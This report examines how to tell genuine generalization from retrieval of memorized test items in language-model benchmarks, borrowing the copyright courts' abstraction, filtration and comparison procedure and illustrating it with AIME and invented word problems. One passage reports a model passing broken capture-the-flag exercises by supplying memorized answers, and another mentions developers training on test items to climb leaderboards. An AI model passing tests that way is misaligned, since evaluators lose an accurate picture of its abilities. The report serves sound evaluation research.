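# Telling generalization from retrieval in AI evaluations, with copyright law's tests as a guide

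## What counts as retrieval and what counts as generalization

Researchers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them fixed sets of questions and counting the right answers. A set of questions and its scoring rule make up a benchmark, and each question is an item. A high score can mean that a model is able to solve problems of that kind, or that its training data included the questions or close variants of them. The presence of test items in training data is called contamination, and it makes the two kinds of success hard to tell apart. Copyright courts face a related problem when they decide whether one author copied another's expression or only used the same ideas. Later sections use the courts' procedure as a guide, but the analogy needs testing because nobody appears to have applied those legal tests to benchmarks before.

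Developers often test models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Problem 1 of the first 2025 paper, for example, asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. *2025 AIME I Problems*, a copy of the exam on the teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, gives the answer, 70, along with hints that lead to a short solution. The two numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Nine times the first minus the second is 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49, and these add up to 70.

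Students took that exam on February 6, 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that still uses the exam as a fairly fresh test. But the problem was perhaps not entirely new. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) searched the web for problems similar to the 2025 ones and found a Quora question asking for which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is the same problem with the first step already done. They found similar versions of eight of the year's thirty AIME problems, mostly the easier ones, and judged that these did not affect their overall results. Their list gives no dates for the pages, so the Quora question may have been posted before or after the exam.

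An answer of 70 doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have done the algebra or learned from the Quora page. If its training data runs past February 2025, it may well have been trained on the exam problem itself, along with the answer.

### How test questions get into training data

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training (pretraining), software splits text from the web, books and code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and ways of working through a problem, along with some passages word for word, especially passages that occur many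 times. Post-training follows, on smaller and more carefully chosen material. The model is trained to imitate worked answers, or it attempts problems with checkable answers and the software reinforces whatever led to a correct attempt. The finished model has no file of its training text, so whatever it recalls comes from the weights, unless the tester gives it a search tool.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that the designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. That safeguard is gone because developers now choose their own training data, which they often do not release, while other people write the tests and often publish them.

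Zhang and colleagues describe several ways test questions can enter a model's training data. Web crawlers collect benchmark files from public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Many benchmarks also draw on material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. And a tester who sends questions to a company's model over the internet gives the company those questions, which it may store and later train on. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, add blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which can keep a problem's structure while changing its wording. They also list deliberate training on test items to climb a leaderboard.

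Post-training sets carry a particular risk of contamination because their contents look so much like test questions. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes a set of 540,000 mathematics problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, where contestants post and discuss problems from the AIME and other contests. To limit contamination, its developers tested only on problems from 2024 and 2025. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the published training data of the open model Olmo 3. They found that a set used for reinforcement learning contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

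Some benchmarks also take questions from older ones, so a training set can include the source of a test's questions. *Concise-9B* (2026), a paper on a small reasoning model, excluded 427 MMLU-Pro questions from its evaluation because they overlapped with training problems. Many of the overlaps arose because MMLU-Pro took questions from the older MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Test items are harder to detect in synthetic data. Developers have models write new training problems based on old ones, and a rewritten problem can keep everything that matters in a test item without sharing any sequence of words with it. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a text a semantic duplicate.

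### Exposure is not retrieval

In this report, exposure means that a model's training data contained an item or an equivalent of it, whether or not this changed any answer. Memorization means that the model's weights encode specific training text strongly enough to affect its output. Retrieval means that the model answers a particular item by recalling material specific to it, either from its weights or from a source it consults during the test. Generalization means that the model succeeds on items whose specific content it has not encountered, using knowledge or methods it learned from other material.

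Retrieval is occasionally obvious. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by the research lab Transluce about capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 passed some broken exercises by supplying memorized answers, which it could hardly have found by working through the exercises. Most benchmark items work properly, though, and for those the record shows only whether the answer was right and, if someone has checked, whether the item was in the training data. Even together, these facts don't establish whether the model retrieved the answer or generalized.

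| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed** | The model recalled the answer, worked it out, or did some of each | Training left no usable trace, or the model can recite the question without being able to solve it |
| **Not exposed** | Generalization, a lucky guess, or an answer the model looked up during the test | The model lacks the ability, or has it and tripped over the instructions or the answer format |

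People tend to forget the top right cell. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, gave three small open models the questions of MMLU and checked whether each could reproduce the answer options exactly. Each model did so for between 6.5% and 7% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was on average 47.2% lower than on the rest, even though most of them seem to have been easy. This doesn't establish that memorizing does harm, because Xu and colleagues did not train the same model with and without the questions, and questions whose options a model can recite may differ from the others in ways nobody measured. The models are also several generations old. But the result is enough to show that a model can have memorized the text of a question and still get it wrong.

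Success on an item the model has not seen is also ambiguous. The model may have guessed, which works one time in four on a four-option question but very rarely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It may also have trained on similar items. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on relatives of some items in a benchmark can raise scores on its other items yet bring almost no gain on related benchmarks. They call this shallow generalization. The model succeeds on questions it has not seen, but the success does not extend beyond the style of one test.

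The remaining case is an exposed model that answers correctly, which is probably the most common case for a well-known public benchmark. The question is whether the same model would have answered correctly if it had been trained without the item. The difference in score between those two models is the exposure effect. Outsiders can almost never observe it directly because that takes a second training run, but a later section covers experiments designed to measure it.

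### A matter of degree

Every answer a model gives draws on its training data. A model that recalls the quadratic formula and applies it to an equation it hasn't seen before is using the skill most mathematics tests are meant to measure. It isn't using that skill if it recalls the equation's two roots from its training data. Many cases fall between these two.

For the AIME problem one can line up possible training texts by how much work they leave. The exam page with 70 printed beside the question leaves none. The Quora page, if someone answered it, leaves little more than an addition. Another contest problem about one linear expression dividing another leaves the model to recognize the trick and carry it through, and a textbook chapter on divisibility leaves more again. No natural boundary appears anywhere along this line. (Judges meet the same difficulty when they sort a play into levels,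 from its exact words up to its bare theme.)

Researchers accordingly put the boundary in different places. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This includes more general problems that the same procedure solves, though a teacher might call some of that ordinary instruction. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, treat contamination as an inherent part of learning, comparable to a student practicing for an exam, and warn that a yes-or-no label for memorization misses the cases in between. Both positions are reasonable, and researchers will not be able to choose between them using data alone.

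The idea that generalization itself comes in levels owes its best-known statement to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet defines generalization, informally, as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and then asks who did the encountering. In system-centric generalization, the situation is new to the system. In developer-aware generalization, it is new to the developer as well, which is a stricter standard, because a developer who knows what is coming can build the preparation in. He then distinguishes four degrees:

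- Absent: nothing about the task is uncertain. A sorting program with a proof of correctness handles every list, but it does not generalize to any of them.
- Local: the system handles new cases of a known kind of task, after dense practice on that kind.
- Broad: it handles a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations its makers could not foresee.
- Extreme: it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it met earlier.

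On this scale, a model that trains on half a million forum problems and then solves next year's AIME has shown local generalization, because the problems are new to it but of a kind that it trained on and its developers knew very well. Chollet warns that enough training data lets a developer "buy" skill at a task in a way that hides how well the system copes with novelty. The levels are qualitative, and Chollet gives no threshold at which local generalization becomes broad, so two careful people could place the same result differently. He also does not treat the lower levels as failures. If the system only needs to handle the task as specified, he regards skill at that task as a perfectly good measure.

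### The line depends on the claim

Psychologists who design tests have long held, following Samuel Messick, that the thing to validate is the inference someone draws from a score. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies this principle to metrics for language systems. Whether recall is legitimate depends on the inference being drawn.

If the claim is that a model knows pharmacology, recalling the right dose is what is being tested, and only recalling the answer key ("question 12, option C") is illegitimate. If the claim is about method, the model may recall the method but not the result. A claim of transfer to a new setting is more demanding, because a worked solution from that setting in the training data undermines it. If the claim is that a model invented something, recalling the method defeats the claim, however well the model applied it. The same correct answer from the same model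 can therefore support the first claim but not the last.

Comparing models is harder because their exposure to the test items can differ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives contamination as a clear case where a test no longer provides a valid comparison between two versions of a system. If only the newer version trained on the items, the gap between their scores reflects both progress and exposure.

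Ideally, then, a benchmark would come with a statement of what its scores are supposed to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how often this happens as part of a study of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to represent. Keyword and automated screening narrowed 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences to 522, from which 29 experts selected and coded 445 that introduced a benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something contested, with many possible meanings or no clear one. This implies that only about four articles in ten offered a definition that most people in the field would accept. Just over half, 53.4%, presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These figures are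 somewhat uncertain because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues suggest that when there is no agreed definition, authors can say what does not count, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. Their worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and think contamination has probably contributed to its rising scores. They are more wary of treating those scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Memorized solutions somewhat weaken the claim about mathematics, but they weaken the claim about reasoning much more.

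The word "reasoning" in a benchmark's description is also weak evidence that recall played no part in the score. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning tests measured something distinct from knowledge tests, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. One explanation is that stronger models tend to be better at everything, so the finding does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are a single ability.

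Once the claim is fixed, whether it holds is an empirical question. Suppose a tester changes the 97 in the AIME problem to 87. The same algebra now gives 49 instead of 56, and the only base that works is 42. A model that had memorized only the original answer, 70, would fail. A model that had learned the trick from a solution page would pass, and so would a model that worked it out without having seen the problem in any form. The altered question can therefore detect recall of the answer but not recall of the method, and testers need other observations to tell the two passing models apart.

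## How courts separate protected expression from unprotected ideas

American courts ask two separate questions in a copyright dispute. The first is whether the defendant copied from the plaintiff's work, and the second is whether copyright protects the material that was copied. A defendant who copied only unprotected material wins the case. People who test language models usually have evidence only on the first question, such as a test question that turned up in the training data, so the courts' treatment of the second is probably more useful to borrow. The best-known procedure for answering the second question comes from Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, a software case in New York. Walker assembled it from much older decisions about ledgers and plays.

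### Ideas are free for anyone to use

Selden's book explained a method of bookkeeping and included ruled pages with headings to illustrate it. Baker published account books with similar pages, and the owner of the copyright in Selden's book sued him. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). The copyright covered Selden's explanation, but anyone could use the method, and using it required pages of roughly that kind. The Court compared this to mathematics, where an author who publishes a method cannot stop an engineer from applying it or from drawing the diagrams that go with it.

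Congress later put the rule into the Copyright Act. Under section 102(b), copyright never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes or illustrates it. Copyright can protect the expression, meaning the author's particular way of presenting the idea.

However, a work contains ideas at many levels of generality, a difficulty Judge Learned Hand addressed in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930). Anne Nichols had written a popular comedy about a feud between a Jewish father and an Irish one whose children marry, and she sued over a film with a similar quarrel. Hand observed that leaving out more and more of what happens in any play produces a series of increasingly general patterns, from the full text to perhaps little more than the title. Protection has to cover more than the exact words, or a plagiarist could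 escape by changing a few of them. But it has to stop at some level of generality, because otherwise the playwright would own the ideas. Nichols lost because Universal's film shared only the general theme of her play.

### A copied program and its rewrite

Software makes the line between idea and expression harder to draw because programs have a practical purpose. Walker contrasted an account of Humpty Dumpty's demise with a recipe for scrambled eggs and thought a program was closer to the recipe.

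The dispute began with CA-SCHEDULER, a program Computer Associates sold for scheduling jobs on IBM mainframes. The mainframes ran one of three operating systems, and a program written for one would not normally run on another. Computer Associates therefore put everything that depended on the operating system into a component called ADAPTER, which translated requests from the rest of the program. Its competitor Altai had a scheduler, ZEKE, that worked with only one of the systems. When customers asked for support for a second, James Williams of Altai recruited an old friend, Claude Arney, a programmer at Computer Associates.

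Arney knew ADAPTER well, and when he left in January 1984 he took copies of its source code, in breach of his employment agreements. He persuaded Williams that ZEKE needed a component of the same type, without saying where he got the idea, and wrote one in a few months. Altai named it OSCAR, and about 30% of the code in this version, OSCAR 3.4, came from ADAPTER.

Altai apparently learned of the copying only when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Williams asked Arney which sections he had copied, and never looked at the ADAPTER code himself. He locked Arney's copy away, kept Arney out of the project and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4. Working from a description of the operating system services that ZEKE used, they rewrote the copied sections in about six months to produce OSCAR 3.5. Altai accepted that it owed $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4. The copyright question on appeal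 was whether OSCAR 3.5 still copied ADAPTER's structure, although it contained none of ADAPTER's code.

### Why one idea per program was too few

In an earlier case, *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), another appeals court had ruled that a program's purpose is its idea, and that everything not necessary to the purpose is expression. The program in that case ran a dental laboratory, so its idea was to manage one efficiently. Since a programmer could organize such a program in many ways, copyright covered the organization the plaintiff had chosen. By the same reasoning, ADAPTER's structure would probably have counted as expression too.

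Walker rejected this rule because a program consists of many smaller programs, each with its own purpose and therefore its own idea. If only the overall purpose is unprotected, the first company to write a program for some task controls ordinary techniques at every level below that purpose. He also thought *Whelan* relied on an outdated understanding of how programs work. The *Whelan* court had wanted to reward programmers for the costly work of designing structure, but the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for that argument in 1991, when it ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

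### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Walker's alternative has three steps. In the first, abstraction, the court breaks the plaintiff's program into levels by retracing the designer's work in reverse, from the code up to the program's overall function. The trial judge, George Pratt, had used five levels. The lowest was object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs, followed by source code, which programmers write. Above these came the parameter lists, which specify the information passed in and out of each subroutine, then the services the program requests from the operating system, and finally the program's general outline.

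In the second step, filtration, the court goes through each level and removes whatever copyright does not protect. It removes some elements because of merger. If there is essentially only one way to express an idea, the expression has merged with the idea, and protecting the expression would give the author a monopoly over the idea. An earlier court had applied this doctrine to the rules of a sweepstakes, which it could not separate from the idea of the contest. Walker extended it to efficient design. In theory a programmer can write a subroutine in many ways, but the need for speed and economy may leave only one or two practical ones.

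His second reason for removing efficient structures was about evidence. All programmers aim for efficiency, so two working separately may well arrive at the same design. Finding that design in both programs is about as good a sign of independent work as of copying, so the court should disregard it. Filtration therefore removes similarities that are weak evidence of where the second program came from, as well as material that nobody can own.

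Courts also exclude elements that outside circumstances dictated, which lawyers call scènes à faire, French for "scenes that have to be done". In a case about several works on the Hindenburg disaster, the court gave no weight to the fact that they all had German beer halls and people saying "Heil Hitler", since almost any story set in Nazi Germany would include such things. Walker listed similar constraints on programmers: the hardware, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' standards, the needs of the customer's industry and accepted programming practice. The court also removes anything in the public domain, such as routines that programmers exchange freely.

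The third step is comparison, in which the court asks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining protected expression and how much the copied part matters to the plaintiff's program as a whole. Pratt, the trial judge, had filtered Altai's program, but Walker wanted courts to filter the plaintiff's. A court that starts from the defendant's program wastes time on material that has nothing to do with the plaintiff, and it may overlook the copying of a small but vital part of the original.

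The difference in order did not affect the result, because very little survived at any level:

| Part of the program | What OSCAR 3.5 shared with ADAPTER | Why it did not infringe |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Virtually no identical lines | Pratt found no similarity at all |
| Parameter lists and macros (single instructions that start a series of operations) | A few resembled protected parts of ADAPTER | The rest were in the public domain or dictated by function; these few were minor, and Computer Associates had not proved substantial similarity |
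| Services requested from the operating system | The lists overlapped | The operating system and the application programs determined which services were necessary |
| Organization charts | Similar layout | The layout was simple and obvious to anyone who knew how the programs worked |

Altai won on the rewrite because the two programs had almost nothing protected in common. It did not have to show that its eight programmers worked without any influence from ADAPTER. Pratt assumed for the sake of argument that Altai had access to the code, and the plan of isolating everything that depended on the operating system had come from ADAPTER through Arney. Copyright law allows a competitor to take such a plan because it is an idea, but trade-secret law may forbid it. Walker's court sent the trade-secret claim back to the trial court. Someone who wants to know whether a training text helped a model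 may care about this sort of influence, which a copyright court does not consider.

The more expression survives filtration, the less closely a copy has to match the original to infringe. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) describes a range from thin to thick protection. A news article that mainly conveys facts has thin protection, so only verbatim or nearly identical copying infringes. A novel with well-developed characters has thick protection, so even a heavily reworded version can infringe if it keeps the characters and the plot. The result of filtration can also change over time, because a feature that was original at first may later become an industry standard.

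Haviv and colleagues also object to equating memorization by a language model with copying in the legal sense. Researchers have extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with other passages from the book, which shows that the weights hold information about the novel. Haviv and colleagues think that whether this establishes copying depends on further facts, including how much of the text the person supplied in the prompt.

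### How a plaintiff proves copying

Whether the defendant copied anything is a separate question from what the defendant was free to take. *The Questionable Origins of the Copyright Infringement Analysis* (Balganesh, 2016) attributes this division to Judge Jerome Frank's opinion in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a case in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of using his work in several successful songs. Under Frank's test, a plaintiff must first prove actual copying, with help from experts if necessary. The jury then decides whether the copying was wrongful, based on the reactions of ordinary listeners.

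Confessions like Arney's are unusual, so plaintiffs generally prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) explains that a court may infer access from the similarity itself if it is striking. The inference depends on how likely the similarity would be without copying, so it is stronger for an unusual paragraph than for a short sorting routine, which two programmers may easily write independently.

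Shared mistakes are particularly good evidence of copying, because an independent author has no reason to make the same ones. Some publishers plant mistakes for this reason. In *Feist*, Rural Telephone had put fictitious listings in its telephone directory, and four of them appeared in Feist's directory, along with some 1,300 other listings identical to Rural's. This proved that Feist had copied the listings, but not that Rural could own them. Feist won because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and the Supreme Court found nothing original in putting them in alphabetical order.

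A defendant who did not copy has a complete answer to the charge, however similar the works are. This is the defence of independent creation. It differs from patent law, where a later inventor can infringe without ever having heard of the earlier one. In practice, the defendant may point to drafts, dates, or a history of producing similar work, or may show that the authors never had access to the original. (A later section covers the equivalent for language models, which is to train one without the text in question.)

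Access and similarity are therefore both evidence of copying, and for many years the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let one partly replace the other. Under its "inverse ratio rule", a plaintiff who proved a high degree of access could win with less similarity. The court abandoned the rule in a case brought by the trustee of a songwriter's estate, who claimed that the opening of Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven" was copied from the song "Taurus". According to the National Law Review, the guitarist Jimmy Page testified that he owned a copy of the album with the song on it. The jury found that the band had access to "Taurus" but had not infringed its copyright. On appeal, the trustee argued that the trial judge should have told the jurors about the rule.

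The appeal went to an enlarged panel of judges (a hearing "en banc"), which can overrule the court's own precedents. The panel overturned the rule, joining four other appeals courts by the count in WilmerHale's *En Banc Court Overturns Rule That a High Degree of Access* (2020). The judges wrote that the rule "defies logic" and creates uncertainty, in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement* (2020). Owning the album gave Page an opportunity to copy, but it did not make the two passages more alike, so strong evidence of access can't help to establish how much protected material the defendant took. Strong similarity can still help to prove access, because copying would explain it.

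According to the summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the trial judge excluded recordings of "Taurus" that the trustee wanted to use as evidence of access, because he feared the jurors would treat them as evidence of similarity. The appeals court did not have to decide whether he was right, since the jury had found access anyway.

### How far to trust the filters

Hand never believed that anyone could draw a precise line between idea and expression. In *Nichols* he wrote, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Thirty years later he still thought that courts could only decide case by case. Walker quoted both remarks and admitted that the limits of protection for program structure were not completely clear, though he expected them to become clearer as courts decided more cases. Many cases can still fall clearly on one side of an unclear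 boundary. For example, by the time of the appeal, nobody disputed that Altai had infringed with OSCAR 3.4.

The filters drew criticism within months. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, argued that efficiency is hard to measure, and that the measures computer scientists use are often too coarse to settle a close case. A judge may have to decide whether a design is "efficient enough" to lose protection, while one side presents alternative designs and the other explains why none of them would have worked. He found the filter for external factors even vaguer. If meeting the needs of a market counts as an external constraint, a program could lose protection by succeeding, since competitors would have to imitate it. In an early case between Atari and Nintendo, the court dealt with the filters in a few lines, which suggested to Butler that judges would apply the test by intuition.

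Butler objected to part of the procedure but considered its first step a major improvement on *Whelan*. He reasoned that programmers work by dividing a task into smaller ones, and a court can follow the same levels without having to pick one as "the" idea. This reasoning applies less well to plays or photographs, whose makers may not have worked through such levels.

Butler also complained that the court avoided the question of how much protection programmers need. Computer Associates had argued that companies would stop investing in program design if competitors could take the results. Walker replied that copyright exists to benefit the public, and that rewarding authors is a means to that end. He also found the predictions of harm unpersuasive, and noted that serious students of the industry had criticized *Whelan* for letting early entrants keep others from using basic techniques. Butler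 objected that the court cited little evidence about the effects either way. Judges have to decide how much of a program to filter out as unprotected, and that decision depends on what they want copyright to achieve.

Courts must also decide which party does the filtering, and the outcome of *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2023) depended on that question. SAS makes statistical software, and World Programming sold a competing product that could run programs written in SAS's language. SAS claimed copyright in the way its software accepted input and laid out its results. World Programming produced evidence that much of this was unprotected, including material from an early version in the public domain and conventional tables and graphs. The trial judge then required SAS to identify what protected material remained. SAS insisted that its choices were creative as a whole and filtered nothing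 out, so the judge dismissed the claim.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that SAS's copyright registration created a presumption of protection, but once the defendant had offered evidence against it, SAS had to show which elements were still protected. Judge Pauline Newman dissented because she thought the accused copier should keep the burden of proving that material is unprotected. Both positions have merit. The plaintiff knows its own work best, but a long list of possible exclusions takes a defendant little effort to produce and may take a plaintiff a great deal of effort to answer.

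### Whether knowing about the copying changes the comparison

Even with perfect filters, somebody has to judge whether the remaining material is similar enough, and that person usually knows by then that the defendant copied. Balganesh and colleagues tested whether this knowledge affects the judgment. They asked 152 people recruited online to rate the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. Half of the design varied a single sentence, so that one group read that the creator of the second image had copied from the first, and the other read that the creator had not known of the first. All participants were told to judge only by the images.

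The group that read about copying gave an average rating of 4.61, compared with 4.28 in the other group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The effect was uneven, though. Two pairs of rugs accounted for much of it, and they were the only pairs with a significant difference of their own. Without them the overall result was weaker (p = 0.068). For a pair based on *American Gothic*, the two groups gave almost identical ratings. (Readers of the journal could not judge most of the pairs for themselves, because its lawyers feared that printing them might infringe copyright.)

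A second experiment used one pair of photographs and told everyone that the second was a copy. Participants who read that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the shot rated the pair's similarity at 7.21 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.71 among those who read that it took ten minutes. Effort therefore seems to have affected how similar the pictures looked, although it is supposed to be irrelevant after *Feist*. Telling participants that the copy had reduced sales of the original made no detectable difference. Only 141 of the 493 participants were tested on sales, because the experimenters dropped that question after the first results and concentrated on the one about effort. Changing a study partway through in response to its results makes the reported probabilities less reliable.

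Balganesh and colleagues acknowledge that a survey lasting a few minutes differs greatly from a trial. Jurors spend more time and have far more information, which could weaken the effect of any single fact or add other biases. The participants also rated similarity but did not decide whether it was substantial, which is the legal question. The shifts were modest, a third of a point on one scale and half a point on the other, so they would probably change the outcome only in close cases, though those are the cases that go to trial. A researcher who knows that a question was in a model's training data could be similarly influenced when judging whether the model's answer looks memorized, although these experiments did not test that.

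One remedy is to give the comparison to experts. Walker allowed this for software because laypeople could not be expected to understand programs, and Pratt had relied on Randall Davis, a computer scientist from MIT. For music, pictures and literature, Walker left the comparison to the ordinary observer. Frank's reasoning in *Arnstein* is still the main argument for doing so. A composer makes money from a song by pleasing listeners, so the relevant loss is whatever the defendant took that pleases them, and a musicologist is no better a judge of that than anyone else.

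### The dispute over the ordinary observer

The Ninth Circuit is now reconsidering the role of the ordinary observer. Its version of the test dates from a 1977 case and has two parts, "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", and a plaintiff must satisfy both. The extrinsic part is objective. Experts may analyze the works piece by piece, and a judge can decide the question. The intrinsic part, as IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) describes it, depends on whether an ordinary observer would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel".

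The phrase comes from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards, which Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* recounts. Most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, were unprotected individually, but the court found infringement because the cards as a whole were so alike. This is a serious challenge to filtration, because an author can be original in combining ordinary elements, and a judge who removes them one by one may have nothing left to compare. Courts accept that a selection and arrangement can be protected, but they differ in how readily they find that it is. In January 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel rejected a claim against the makers of *Top Gun: Maverick*. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) presents the decision as an example of strict filtering and of the limits on selection-and-arrangement arguments.

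On the same day, another panel ruled in a case against the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D. She had tattooed a portrait of Miles Davis on a friend and admitted working from a 1989 photograph by Jeffrey Sedlik. A jury found no infringement. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict* reports that the panel upheld the verdict, but two of its judges wrote separately to criticize the test. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) reports their complaint that the intrinsic part makes results unpredictable and favors defendants on appeal. A defendant who loses can ask the appeals court to review the objective part, but a plaintiff who loses because the jury felt no similarity has almost nothing to appeal. Both judges wanted a more objective standard.

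The jurors knew that the tattoo came from the photograph and still found no infringement, so knowledge of copying doesn't always lead jurors to find infringement. But a single verdict can't refute a small average effect in the experiments, and nobody knows how those jurors would have decided if they hadn't known about the copying.

In June 2026 Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, ordered a rehearing en banc and vacated the panel's opinion, which no longer has legal force. At the hearing that autumn, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. A group of copyright scholars had filed a brief supporting Von Drachenberg. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

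The Ninth Circuit is not the only court without a settled method. *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (Asay, 2023) found that courts had no dominant approach to deciding whether a taking was wrongful, and that a single opinion typically combined several tests. When deciding whether the defendant had actually copied, courts seldom used experts or even compared the works closely, despite what textbooks say. These findings do not measure how often two judges would filter the same work in the same way, which would be the most useful figure. Asay still thinks the two-part structure is worth keeping. He recommends that courts take the question of actual copying more seriously, keep it distinct from wrongful taking, and decide wrongful taking mainly by asking what copyright does not protect.

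## Applying the copyright procedure to a test question

In an invented test question in the style of GSM8K, a baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells three quarters of the rolls. The task is to find how many are left. The baker starts with 180 rolls and sells 135, which leaves 45. Suppose a model answers 45, and its training data included both the question and the answer.

In the analogy, the training text is the plaintiff's work and the model's answer is the defendant's. A court would decide whether the defendant took protected expression, while a tester wants to know whether the model needed something that only this item could have supplied. Because these questions differ, the courts' procedure may help with some parts of the tester's problem and mislead on others.

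### Five levels of one item

In the abstraction step, Walker's court worked upward from a program's code to its general function. A tester can work upward from an item's exact words to the general skill, and write a question for each level:

| Level | What stays the same | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Everything | A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells three quarters of the rolls. How many are left? | 45 |
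| Reworded | The story and the numbers | Fifteen rolls fit on a tray, and a bakery bakes 12 full trays. If customers buy 75% of the rolls, how many remain? | 45 |
| New numbers | The story and the structure | A baker fills 16 trays with 25 rolls each and sells four fifths of the rolls. How many are left? | 80 |
| New setting | The method | A hall has 18 rows of 20 seats, and the audience fills two thirds of them. How many seats are empty? | 120 |
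| General arithmetic | The basic skills | Mia reads three eighths of a 240-page book on Monday and 35 pages on Tuesday. How many pages has she read? | 125 |

No rule fixes the right number of levels. Another tester might add a level where only one number changes, or combine two of these. Hand had the same freedom when he sorted a play into patterns.

The next step, filtration, removes whatever any competent solver's answer would share with the item. The tester starts from the item rather than the model's answer, just as Walker started from the plaintiff's program. Bakers, trays and "how many are left" are removed because they are stock elements of school problems, the equivalent of scènes à faire. The tester also removes standard facts, such as that 12 times 15 is 180 and that selling three quarters leaves one quarter.

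The procedure excludes the steps of the solution from the comparison for a reason that resembles merger. A solver can take a quarter of 180, or notice that a quarter of 12 trays is three trays and multiply 3 by 15. There are few other sensible routes. If the model's working and the printed solution follow the same route, the match is almost no evidence of where the model learned it.

Only the combination of 12, 15 and three quarters with the answer 45 remains. The question's writer chose those numbers fairly freely, although the total had to be divisible by four. A model can calculate 45 from general knowledge, but it can recall that 45 goes with this question only if it was trained on the question or a close variant.

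The last step, comparison, has to change. A court compares two works directly, but comparing answers wouldn't help here because a correct answer is 45 whether the model recalled it or worked it out. The tester instead compares the model's success on questions that keep the remainder with its success on questions that don't. The most informative comparison is between reworded questions, which keep the remainder, and questions with new numbers, which remove it.

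The tester should choose the levels and the filters before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a level was unfair if a favored model failed it.

### Reading an accuracy profile

A single item gives only a right or a wrong answer, so the tester needs many. Suppose she writes 200 items like the baker's, each at all five levels, and gives them to two models. These results are invented:

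| Level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 96% | 90% |
| Reworded | 94% | 89% |
| New numbers | 61% | 88% |
| New setting | 58% | 87% |
| General arithmetic | 57% | 88% |

With 200 questions per level, the standard error is about two percentage points for a score near 90% and about three and a half for a score near 60%. The small differences between neighboring rows could therefore be due to chance. Model A's drop of 33 points when the numbers change is far too large to be.

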